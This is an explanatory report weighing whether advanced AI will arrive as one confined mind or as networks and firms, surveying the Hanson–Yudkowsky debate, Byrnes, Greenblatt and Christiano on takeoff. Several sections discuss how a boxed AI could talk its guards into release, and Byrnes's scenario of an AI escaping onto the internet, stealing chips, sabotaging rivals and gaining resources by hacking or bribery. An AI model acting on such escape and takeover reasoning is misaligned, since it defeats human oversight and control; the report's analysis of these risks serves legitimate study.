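# Will human-like AI first appear as one mind in a box, or as firms and networks?

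## What the "AI in a box" picture claims

In the "AI in a box" picture of advanced artificial intelligence, a single project builds a single machine with a mind roughly as broad as a person's before anyone else comes close. The builders seal it off from the outside world except for a narrow channel that they watch, and decide later whether to give it more freedom. Parts of the picture date from the 1960s. Some writers have used it as a forecast of how powerful AI will arrive, others as a proposal for handling it safely.

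Critics think advanced AI is unlikely to arrive as one mind in a box, at least soon. Some expect "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in which a network of AI systems has general ability though no single system does. AGI means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ. Other critics hold that superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the best humans in nearly every field, is older than computers. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that it has existed in collective form for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

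### Four separate claims

The picture contains four claims:

1. The AI is human-like. It is one system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, able to learn and act across most tasks.
2. The AI is in confinement. It can affect the outside world only through a narrow, watched channel.
3. One project gets there well ahead of everyone else.
4. The ability belongs to one mind, and not to many minds working together.

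"Human-like" here describes what a system can do and leaves open whether it feels anything. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly stipulated in *The Singularity* that intelligence, for his argument, is a matter of outward behaviour and dispositions to behave. Breadth of ability matters more than excellence in one field. A machine that could beat every living mathematician would still not be human-like if it could not also learn an unfamiliar firm's bookkeeping or settle a dispute between neighbours.

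Confinement can be partial or temporary. A laboratory might seal a system for a month of tests and then connect it to the internet, so the claim must specify when the system is confined. The natural choice is when it first becomes human-like.

How far one project can get ahead depends on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. Many writers expect this to be an intelligence explosion, which Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. In a local takeoff, one project outgrows the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, the growth spreads across the economy and no project gets far ahead. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records the arguments about takeoff between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on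 the dangers of AI, in 2008 and again in a live debate in 2011.

The way companies now build AI makes it hard to count minds. A company first trains a large neural network, called the base model, and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. One base model can drive many agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a browser or code. Many agents working on one task at the same time form a swarm. A swarm of a thousand copies of one base model is one mind if we count trained networks, but a thousand if we count running agents. A better test is whether the group can solve problems that no member could solve alone, even with the group's total computing power. If it can, the group has collective intelligence, and the claim about a single mind is doubtful even though one company trained every copy.

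None of the four claims implies another. A company could build a human-like system and sell access to it over the internet from the first day. A chess program on a computer with no network connection is confined but nothing like a human mind. Five rival laboratories could each finish a single human-like mind in the same month, leaving no leader. One project could lead the world by years with ten thousand cooperating agents, each rather limited.

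The full picture requires all four claims, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They are probably not independent, because a long lead makes confinement more likely. A project far ahead of its rivals can spend a year on sealed testing, while one with a competitor two months behind loses customers every month it keeps its AI sealed. With the same 50% chances, 6% would therefore be too low. But someone convinced of one claim still needs reasons to accept the other three.

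### Two senses of "box"

The word "box" has two meanings in these debates, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

In the older sense, a box is a sealed system. Yudkowsky (2002) opened a page about the idea with an imagined proposal to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. This box is a safety measure, and it can be any size and hold an AI built by any number of people. A government could spend a decade and fill a valley with computers, and the AI would still be in a box as long as the channel stayed narrow.

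The other sense comes from the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". *Tracing the steps*, an essay looking back on the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, presents this as Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario, in which an AI starts very small, improves by rewriting its own source code, and ends up outcompeting the rest of the world. The phrase describes how and where a powerful AI gets built (suddenly, by a small team, on little hardware). It doesn't mean that the AI is sealed off, because a sealed AI couldn't outcompete anyone.

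Builders seal a system in a box to limit its effect on the world, while the basement story is about a system whose effect has no limit. Yudkowsky's association with both ideas makes them easier to confuse. He argued that a sealed box would fail against a mind much better than a human one, and he took seriously the idea that such a mind might come from a basement.

The basement scenario is also narrower than the claim that one project gets well ahead, since a company with a hundred thousand employees and the world's largest data centres could have a huge lead. Evidence that powerful AI takes enormous amounts of hardware therefore counts heavily against the basement scenario and much less against a single leader, and it doesn't bear on whether the AI is sealed off. Evidence that companies routinely let their systems browse the web would count against the sealed box but wouldn't help settle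 who is ahead.

### How the picture took shape

Most later writers start from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

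Good wrote of a single machine, and later writers kept the singular, but his reasoning doesn't need it. A hundred firms, each improving on the others' machines, would also drive an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's more formal version makes this easier to see. He used "AI" for intelligence at or above the level of an average human, "AI+" for intelligence above that of the cleverest human, and "AI++" for something as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. It follows that there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention gets in the way. He noted that he used "AI" partly as a mass term, like "water". The premises don't specify how many systems there are, who owns them or whether they are in a box, so one can accept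 the whole argument and still reject three of the four claims in the picture.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) questioned whether greater-than-human intelligence had to be a single machine mind. He listed four routes to it, and a computer that becomes "awake" was only one. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI. He also thought that the internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing fastest of all the projects he listed and might arrive first. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a "society of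 mind" with many competent components, a phrase he took from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. He wondered what becomes of the self when pieces of it can merge and multiply, and swarms of AI copies now raise a similar question.

Vinge also doubted that confinement would work. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could hold superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner last about five minutes for the guards, so the prisoner could spend a decade choosing what to say, but the guards would have time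 to read only a few sentences. Vinge also doubted rules built into the mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would then favour the more dangerous model. This second argument seems stronger for the near term, since it depends on competition rather than a million-fold gap in speed.

Yudkowsky used text-chat role-plays to test whether words alone could persuade a determined person to release a sealed AI. He played the AI and won both runs in 2002, but lost two of three later runs, according to the wiki entry *AI-box experiment*. He called the results anecdotal, and because humans played both parts, they can show only that some people's resolve is weaker than they expect.

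Chalmers gave the most careful account of the sealed box, which he called the "leakproof" singularity. His version is a simulated world inside a computer, where many AI systems live and act freely, perhaps creating better systems over many generations. People watch from outside and decide whether the systems are benign enough to let out. He was hopeful about this approach at first. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about a talk he gave, reports that he called evolution in such a world the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence.

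By the 2010 paper he had concluded that a leakproof world is impossible or at least pointless, and that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and merely observing it lets information out. If the system can talk, it can tell people which diseases it would cure if released. Even if it cannot talk, it can use any human texts it has read to work out how its observers think, and act accordingly. The builders would have to stop information from getting in as well as out, and even then the design of the simulated world would give the system hints about its designers.

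Chalmers thought boxing had better prospects in the early stages, before superintelligence, and still recommended starting AI in virtual worlds, with little information going in and no easy exits. If the systems proved benign, people could first allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code. He acknowledged that the host computer would limit the speed of everything inside, and that many of the benefits of advanced AI may come from access that a boxed system would not have.

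The best-known arguments against confining an AI to a box, Vinge's fast prisoner and Chalmers's psychologist in a simulated world, concern minds far beyond the human level. They matter less for a forecast about the first human-like system, which might be quite possible to confine. But Vinge's point about competition and Chalmers's about lost benefits both suggest that its builders would be in a hurry to let it out.

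"Near term" has no agreed length in this literature. In this report, it means about the next five years, from late 2026 to late 2031. Some old forecasts end in or near that period. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

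### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect can exceed human ones. These distinctions make it easier to discuss the difference between one mind and many.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a detailed computer simulation of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. The simulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

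EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following Bostrom's book, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. An example would be a research community so much larger and better organised than today's that it far outperformed every present institution. Ordinary companies are the closest existing thing, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Part of the disagreement with people like Weyl is therefore about how capable a group must be to count as superintelligent.

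A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can think in ways that humans in practice cannot, just as a human can follow a proof that no dog ever will. Vinge had already used a dog to make the same distinction. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight.

A mind in a box could be superintelligent through speed or quality. Only collective superintelligence requires many minds. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, observed that a group is at a disadvantage because it needs tasks that divide into parts and has to spend effort on communication. One person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. She inferred that a comparable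 fast mind could do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. Grace considered the objection that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, and answered that a single fast system could also try varied approaches, one after another. Her answer makes the large assumption that the fast system can get outside its own habits of thought.

Bostrom expected the forms of superintelligence to differ in what they could do directly, but he thought each could eventually create the others and so achieve the same things. A good enough collective could design a quality superintelligence, and a fast mind could copy itself to form a collective. On that view, networks and single minds may both eventually appear, and the disagreement is over which comes first.

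## The case for a single mind built in one place

Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but the difference gave humans control of the planet before any other species could catch up. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected AI to repeat this, with a single project in the position of early humans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the algorithms of the brain, revived much of the argument in 2025. Others reach a similar conclusion without assuming any new discovery, by supposing that one laboratory's model becomes good enough for its copies to do all the work.

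### Yudkowsky's argument in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a book in 2013, opens with Hanson's doubts that a small team could take over the world by using its tools to build better tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the public the computer mouse in 1968 and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two times something did take over the world, first with the earliest living things and later with the human brain. His answer was "recursivity" and cumulative advantage. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes the competitor itself. Cumulative advantage means that winning once makes it easier to win again.

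A computer mouse makes an engineer a little quicker, but it doesn't improve the brain that designs the next mouse. In recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, the designer itself gets better, so the next improvement can come sooner.

Suppose the first version of the AI takes twelve months to double its own research speed. If the next doubling requires the same amount of research, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and any number of doublings fits inside two years. But if each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, every one takes twelve months. The pace therefore depends largely on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Yudkowsky thought they would not. According to Byrnes, he considers human brains very inefficient and human institutions worse, which would leave many improvements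 for a better researcher to find.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect an AI project's gains to stay inside it, although even an explosion of this kind could spread across many projects, as the mouse spread to every office. Competing AIs with different designs share fewer standards, so a trick that speeds up one AI's memory may be useless to an AI with no such memory. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists who had similar values, but projects with different values, each hoping to reach a "Holy Grail" first, have strong reasons to keep their discoveries secret. Computers are also harder to share than designs, which any number of people can use. An AI that seized the poorly defended computing power on the internet might then defend it against other AIs.

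Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human tool teams. Yudkowsky's argument from different designs has also weakened, at least for language models, the text-trained neural networks behind today's chatbots. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI methods as an evolutionary tree in which all of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor, a design from 2017. A rival can copy a trick much more easily when it is already training the same sort of network. Yudkowsky's argument would be strong again if one group found a very different design, as Byrnes expects.

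### An undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that takeoff could be sudden even without recursive self-improvement. He thinks researchers have not yet found the right kind of learning algorithm, and that once they get it working, they will need little more to reach superintelligence.

Byrnes's existence proof is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design for the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. So an algorithm compact enough for a genome to specify can learn nearly anything that people do. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish)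 core of intelligence". He concludes that nobody has found this algorithm, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex and simulations based on them remain toys.

Such an algorithm would make a patchwork of specialist systems unnecessary. Byrnes points out that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how. Someone using an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within hours, without a research project to adapt their brain to the robot. Byrnes expects one AI design to manage new tasks in the same way.

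Byrnes doesn't expect this of language models, "not soon, not ever". For example, he predicts that they will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. When a commenter asked whether another 25 years and vastly more computing power would change that, he held to his answer. He declined to argue for the claim in the post, though, and said that events would probably settle it quite soon. A reader can accept everything he says about the brain and still expect language models to reach superintelligence first.

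The algorithm could still be undiscovered despite the money at stake, though Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. People took a remarkably long time to put wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

Several commenters objected that the brain looks far messier than a language model, so it is odd to cite it as evidence for a simple core of intelligence. Byrnes answered that much of the mess is irrelevant. For example, the brain specifies which muscles to contract to vomit, which an AI doesn't need.

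*New Paradigms Won't Save You* raises a different doubt, arguing that human-level AI will very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning, as language models do. Byrnes agrees that his algorithm would be a form of machine learning, but he thinks two machine learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same hardware.

### How much hardware and how much work

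Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could run a human-level mind at human speed, and could train it from scratch with less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and to go from a random start to adult ability in a couple of weeks. He bases these figures on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend them in the post.

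One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* tested Byrnes's hardware claim by estimating how much memory a brain-like network would need. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. A network a hundred times smaller, stored at two bits per connection, would still need about 250 gigabytes. Nobody knows whether a machine needs anything like one stored number per connection. But 100 terabytes would fit on a little over three thousand such cards, which is too many for a basement but well within a large company's means. If Byrnes is wrong about hardware, fewer groups could build the mind, but one of them could still build it first.

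Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a broader objection. He thinks computing power drives progress, so any new method will first work in a wasteful form on a huge cluster. He expects someone to train a cruder system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The cruder system might at first need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime of learning, and he thinks closing that gap would take a while. Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of the waste early, while the method still looks like a toy. He argues that nobody would sit through a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could shorten it.

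They disagree most about how much work it would take to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Byrnes estimates perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, and fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI agents take over the research of a leading AI company.

His main reason, apart from the simple core, is that the systems learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which quickly brings them close to what people already know, but it is unclear how they would go much further. A brain-like AI would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but the same process then takes it past that level with little extra work. Engineers could also add neurons, speed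 it up and run many copies. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would allow the method to do impressive things but still keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He expects the whole transition to take at most about two years, and thinks a single training run might complete it within a week.

Greenblatt answered that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He wrote that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet reaching them took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also spent years within the human range, and he estimated that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play. He expects developers to mix imitation into any new method because it brings useful results sooner, and this would produce a series of weaker systems first.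 Another commenter added that evolution proceeds by small steps that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm might contain twenty separate innovations. The first few might give a weak or very expensive AGI, and the rest might take years to find.

Byrnes accepts that weaker versions of the new method will exist, but he thinks hardly anyone will notice them, because language models will already do everything they can do, more cheaply. He expects the new method to be nearly finished by the time it does something important that language models can't. He also doubts that imitation would help, since a person whose brain made them repeat whatever they heard would probably understand less. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt replied that, on this comparison, language models would automate much human work first, and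 the new method would then take a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake them, far more than a project in a basement would have.

Yudkowsky had defended sudden jumps in a similar way in 2021, in a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argued for a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky said that an almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, he said, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

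Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work done after the new method can beat language models at something important, which makes it less startling. As language models improve, that starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so less work remains whether or not intelligence has a simple core. The figure could therefore be right even if the method took thousands of people decades to develop.

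In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that widely quoted estimates of progress in language models are misleading. According to these estimates, the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months or so, which suggests a long series of improvements of the kind Greenblatt expects. Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the switch to the Transformer, the network design that language models use. As one check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggested that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 times from better learning algorithms, 2.5 times from engineering and 8 times from better data.

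He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given method can do, so a new method would also mature quickly. He calls this weak evidence and says that he has never trained a language model. In his breakdown, algorithms and engineering together produced a 12.5-fold gain in seven years, and at that rate a thousandfold inefficiency would take about nineteen years to remove. So his conclusion holds only if the first working version is already fairly efficient, which Greenblatt disputes.

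In June 2025, Byrnes estimated that the new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. He wouldn't rule out 2030, because the field took only five years to get from the first language models to GPT-4, but he doubted it would come sooner. If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance of it arriving before the end of 2031 would be less than a tenth.

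Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks before a larger group builds powerful AI. This event is narrower than the one Byrnes forecast, which allows two years. Greenblatt also thought the huge investment in AI since 2008 counts against the basement view by about two to one, since people who held that view had no reason to expect such investment. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the view would drop to about 33%.

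### One model and its copies

A single mind could also come from methods that already exist. Byrnes compares this route with his own using Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows is optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so that a handful of people can supply enough optimisation power. AI 2027 predicts that recalcitrance will be high and rise steeply, but that optimisation power will rise faster because AI will supply it.

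The effort can rise so fast because a laboratory can put many copies of its base model to work on research. If 100,000 copies worked at ten times human speed, they would do a million person-years of research in a year, so even the amount of work in AI 2027 could be done in a few years. Improving the base model improves every copy at once, whereas a firm has to train its employees one at a time. The laboratory would also need few outside specialists if the same model could serve as programmer, chip designer and lawyer.

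In this version, the mind appears in one place because only a few companies can afford the training. Cost doesn't explain why one of them would leave the others behind, since they all use similar methods and may be only months apart. Proponents usually answer that automated research would widen a small lead. If copies of the AI fit ten years of ordinary progress into one year, a laboratory with a three-month lead would have technology two and a half years ahead of its rivals'. The size of the gap depends on how much of the research AI can automate and how much of it rivals can copy.

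This seems the stronger version of the case for the next five years, because it doesn't depend on a new discovery. Greenblatt thought that if AGI arrives before 2035, it has about a 65% chance of coming from scaling up language models, including further training on practical tasks. With much less confidence, he put the chance that superintelligence comes from the same source at perhaps 30%. But he expected a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, lasting from about six months to a few years.

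### No warning and no rival

The fast takeoff Byrnes predicts would leave almost no time to react. Two years or less before superintelligence, the new AI would be obscure and less useful than the language models of the day. Its developers would have little reason to release it, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for hardware and their engineers' time would be better spent improving it. The public would see no early accidents, and safety researchers would have nothing similar to practise on. Governments that monitored every giant data centre could miss it.

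Tests inside the laboratory might not help much either. The AI would keep learning, so it could fail to understand something during a test and work it out the following week. A developer with a long lead and excellent secrecy could go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. Although he defends the idea of a single mind built in one place, he mainly expects a superintelligence to escape onto the internet in a world much like today's.

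He also expects the AI to have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could crush or co-opt all its competitors if it chose to. Christiano had hoped that well-behaved AI systems would prevent this by first using up the world's "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a hostile AI could use to grow, such as badly secured computers. Byrnes replies that a much cleverer AI would still find many opportunities that ordinary AIs had been unable to see. Intermediate stages don't reassure him, because he thinks at least one step would be large enough for the new AI to overwhelm everything before it.

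Byrnes thinks training needs only a few chips. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once they knew the method, so one might expect many superintelligences rather than one. He answers that the first AI to steal some chips would become better at getting more, and could sabotage its competitors before they finished. A single mind would then dominate only if it moved faster than the method spread, so even a few weeks' lead for the first group could matter a great deal.

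A commenter argued that people would have time to respond because such an AI would still depend on them for electricity, spare parts and chip factories. Byrnes thought it could get what it needed within weeks through hacking, hiring, bribery or trickery. He added that a few robots with solar panels and salvaged chips could eventually rebuild the rest without human help. The commenter accepted that this could work with off-grid power, but expected it to be slow and painful.

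The mind in Byrnes's scenario is single only in its design and origin. He describes the end result as a million sped-up, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all based on one algorithm and able to merge what they learn. The danger he sees is that every copy would share any flaw in the original AI's motives.

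## The case against a single boxed mind in the near term

Byrnes's scenario requires one group to get far ahead before others learn its method. Hanson doubted in 2008 that this could happen, and later critics have objected to other parts of the scenario. Most of their arguments are against a single project with a long lead, or against a single mind. Their main argument against confinement is that companies want to sell what they build. Some of these critics still expect human-like AI.

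### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars on rounds of mutual improvement, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main gains for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it intends to enter them and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that if an innovation really did look much bigger than farming, it should have at least as large an impact.

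Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying the plan. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools, and his team's 1968 demonstration included the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext (the linked text of today's web). He saw what computers were good for long before most people did, and his skilled team worked on tools for making better tools. But the tools didn't make the team exceptionally productive, even at improving the tools.

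Hanson thinks more foresight would not have helped Engelbart much, even if Engelbart had travelled through time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A spreadsheet, for example, takes one clever idea, but making it good enough for accountants also takes years of complaints about printing, rounding and error messages. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, should succeed with a plan that seems absurd for a company.

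This argument counts against the claim that one project gets well ahead, especially if that project is a small secret group in a basement, because such a group has no community of users. It is weaker against a laboratory that can run a million copies of its model, since the copies could be both the builders and the users. Engelbart is also only one case, and his tools never made his engineers smarter.

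### What decides the size of a lead

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor leads the rest, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Some concern resources, such as whether the first firm to grab something valuable can defend it cheaply. Others concern the law, or customers who all want the same product because everyone else has it. Information leaks, lumpy design and shared standards seem most useful for thinking about AI.

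The more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it, which keeps leads short. Hanson used such leaks to explain why some past revolutions had one winner and others had many. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because the losers could copy almost none of the winners' innovations. Farmers could copy their neighbours' seeds and ploughs, so early farmers gained much smaller leads.

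AI companies look more like the farmers, since their engineers change jobs and their customers can study the products. But Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, pointed out that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He wrote that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets were impossible, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. The value of a short secret depends on the pace of progress. If AI ability doubles every year, a three-month secret puts its owner about 19% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the same secret makes the owner's AI eight times as capable as its rivals'.

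A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose quality depended on one yes-or-no choice, and each team had an even chance of getting it right. Half the teams would have a working product and the rest would have nothing. With a thousand such choices of equal weight, nearly every team would get between 450 and 550 right, and the winner would be only slightly ahead. AI would be close to the thousand-choice case if it depends on thousands of small insights, as Hanson thinks, and close to the one-choice case if intelligence has a simple core, as Byrnes thinks.

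Shared standards make leaks more useful, because competitors can understand what they copy and fit it into their own products. Yudkowsky pointed out that differences in design could make leaks less useful, but rival laboratories' language models are now rather similar.

A single crucial insight gives its discoverer a large lead, but it is also the easiest kind of advance to steal, because one departing employee can carry it in their head. A thousand small improvements are too many for anyone to take this way, though each one matters less. A secret algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would therefore tend to produce a large but short lead, which the first group would have to use quickly.

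### An economy of copied people

Hanson's own scenario includes human-like AI. He said the form of AI he understood best was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular person's brain and run a computer model of it that thinks and talks as the person would. He later called these minds "ems". They would be fully human-like, but huge numbers of them would work for competing owners in the economy. The scenario keeps only the first of the four claims.

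Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he expected most of them to fail within a decade. He doubted that the first group to produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation would be much more than a year ahead, because there are few different ways to emulate a brain and news of the success would attract enormous investment.

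The first ems might cost more to run than a human worker earns, so groups would then compete to make them cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. Once ems became substantially cheaper than the members of some profession, some group would start selling them despite the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be too tempting. The first group to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems, and a third group might end up with the cheapest ones. Hanson thought the leader might make trillions of dollars, or that its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but that no group would take over.

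The economy as a whole would change much more. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that slow human population growth holds back today's economy, but factories could make ems as fast as anyone wanted them. Wages would fall to near subsistence, and the economy would double roughly every month instead of every fifteen years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes clans of copies living in vast virtual cities at up to a thousand times human speed, while retired humans live off their investments.

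Hanson extrapolated his growth figures from the last two changes in the economy, which is very little evidence. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that, if the next change follows the same pattern, growth will speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that output doubles every week to every month. (A week looks too short, since dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.) Even if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he thought output might start doubling annually within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. This takeoff would be global, but hardly slower than the local one that Yudkowsky feared.

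Hanson also didn't expect any of this soon. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, quotes him as saying that the transition is likely to come "sometime in the next few centuries", perhaps through ems and perhaps through more alien forms of AI. If he is right about the date, human-like AI probably won't appear by 2031, whether as one mind or as many.

Shulman objected to the em scenario because copying makes it easy to build a very large and very loyal team. The first group could scan a few skilled people who share an ideology, run millions of copies of them, and buy up much of the world's computing hardware. A government could test the copies for loyalty and restore any that drifted from a saved version. Hanson replied that companies would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal, and that copies might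 fall out as twins do. He also told Shulman that the objections sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Yudkowsky sided with Shulman and added that anyone who could make ems a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them smarter.

Hanson's reply seems reasonable for companies but less so for a determined government. It is weaker still for copies of a language model, because a developer can train the model to cooperate before copying it, and the copies have no families or careers to fight over.

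### Weaker AI would come first

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) takes up some of Hanson's earlier doubts, but its argument doesn't depend on brain scans or on AI being far off. In the passages he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would transform the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. So by the time the best AI arrives, its owner will face rivals who already have very good AI.

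Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, a fast takeoff would also count as slow, because any four years that include a one-year doubling also include a doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the starting point in his essay, doubling takes about 23 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

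"Slow" is a misleading word for this. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the essay describes, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

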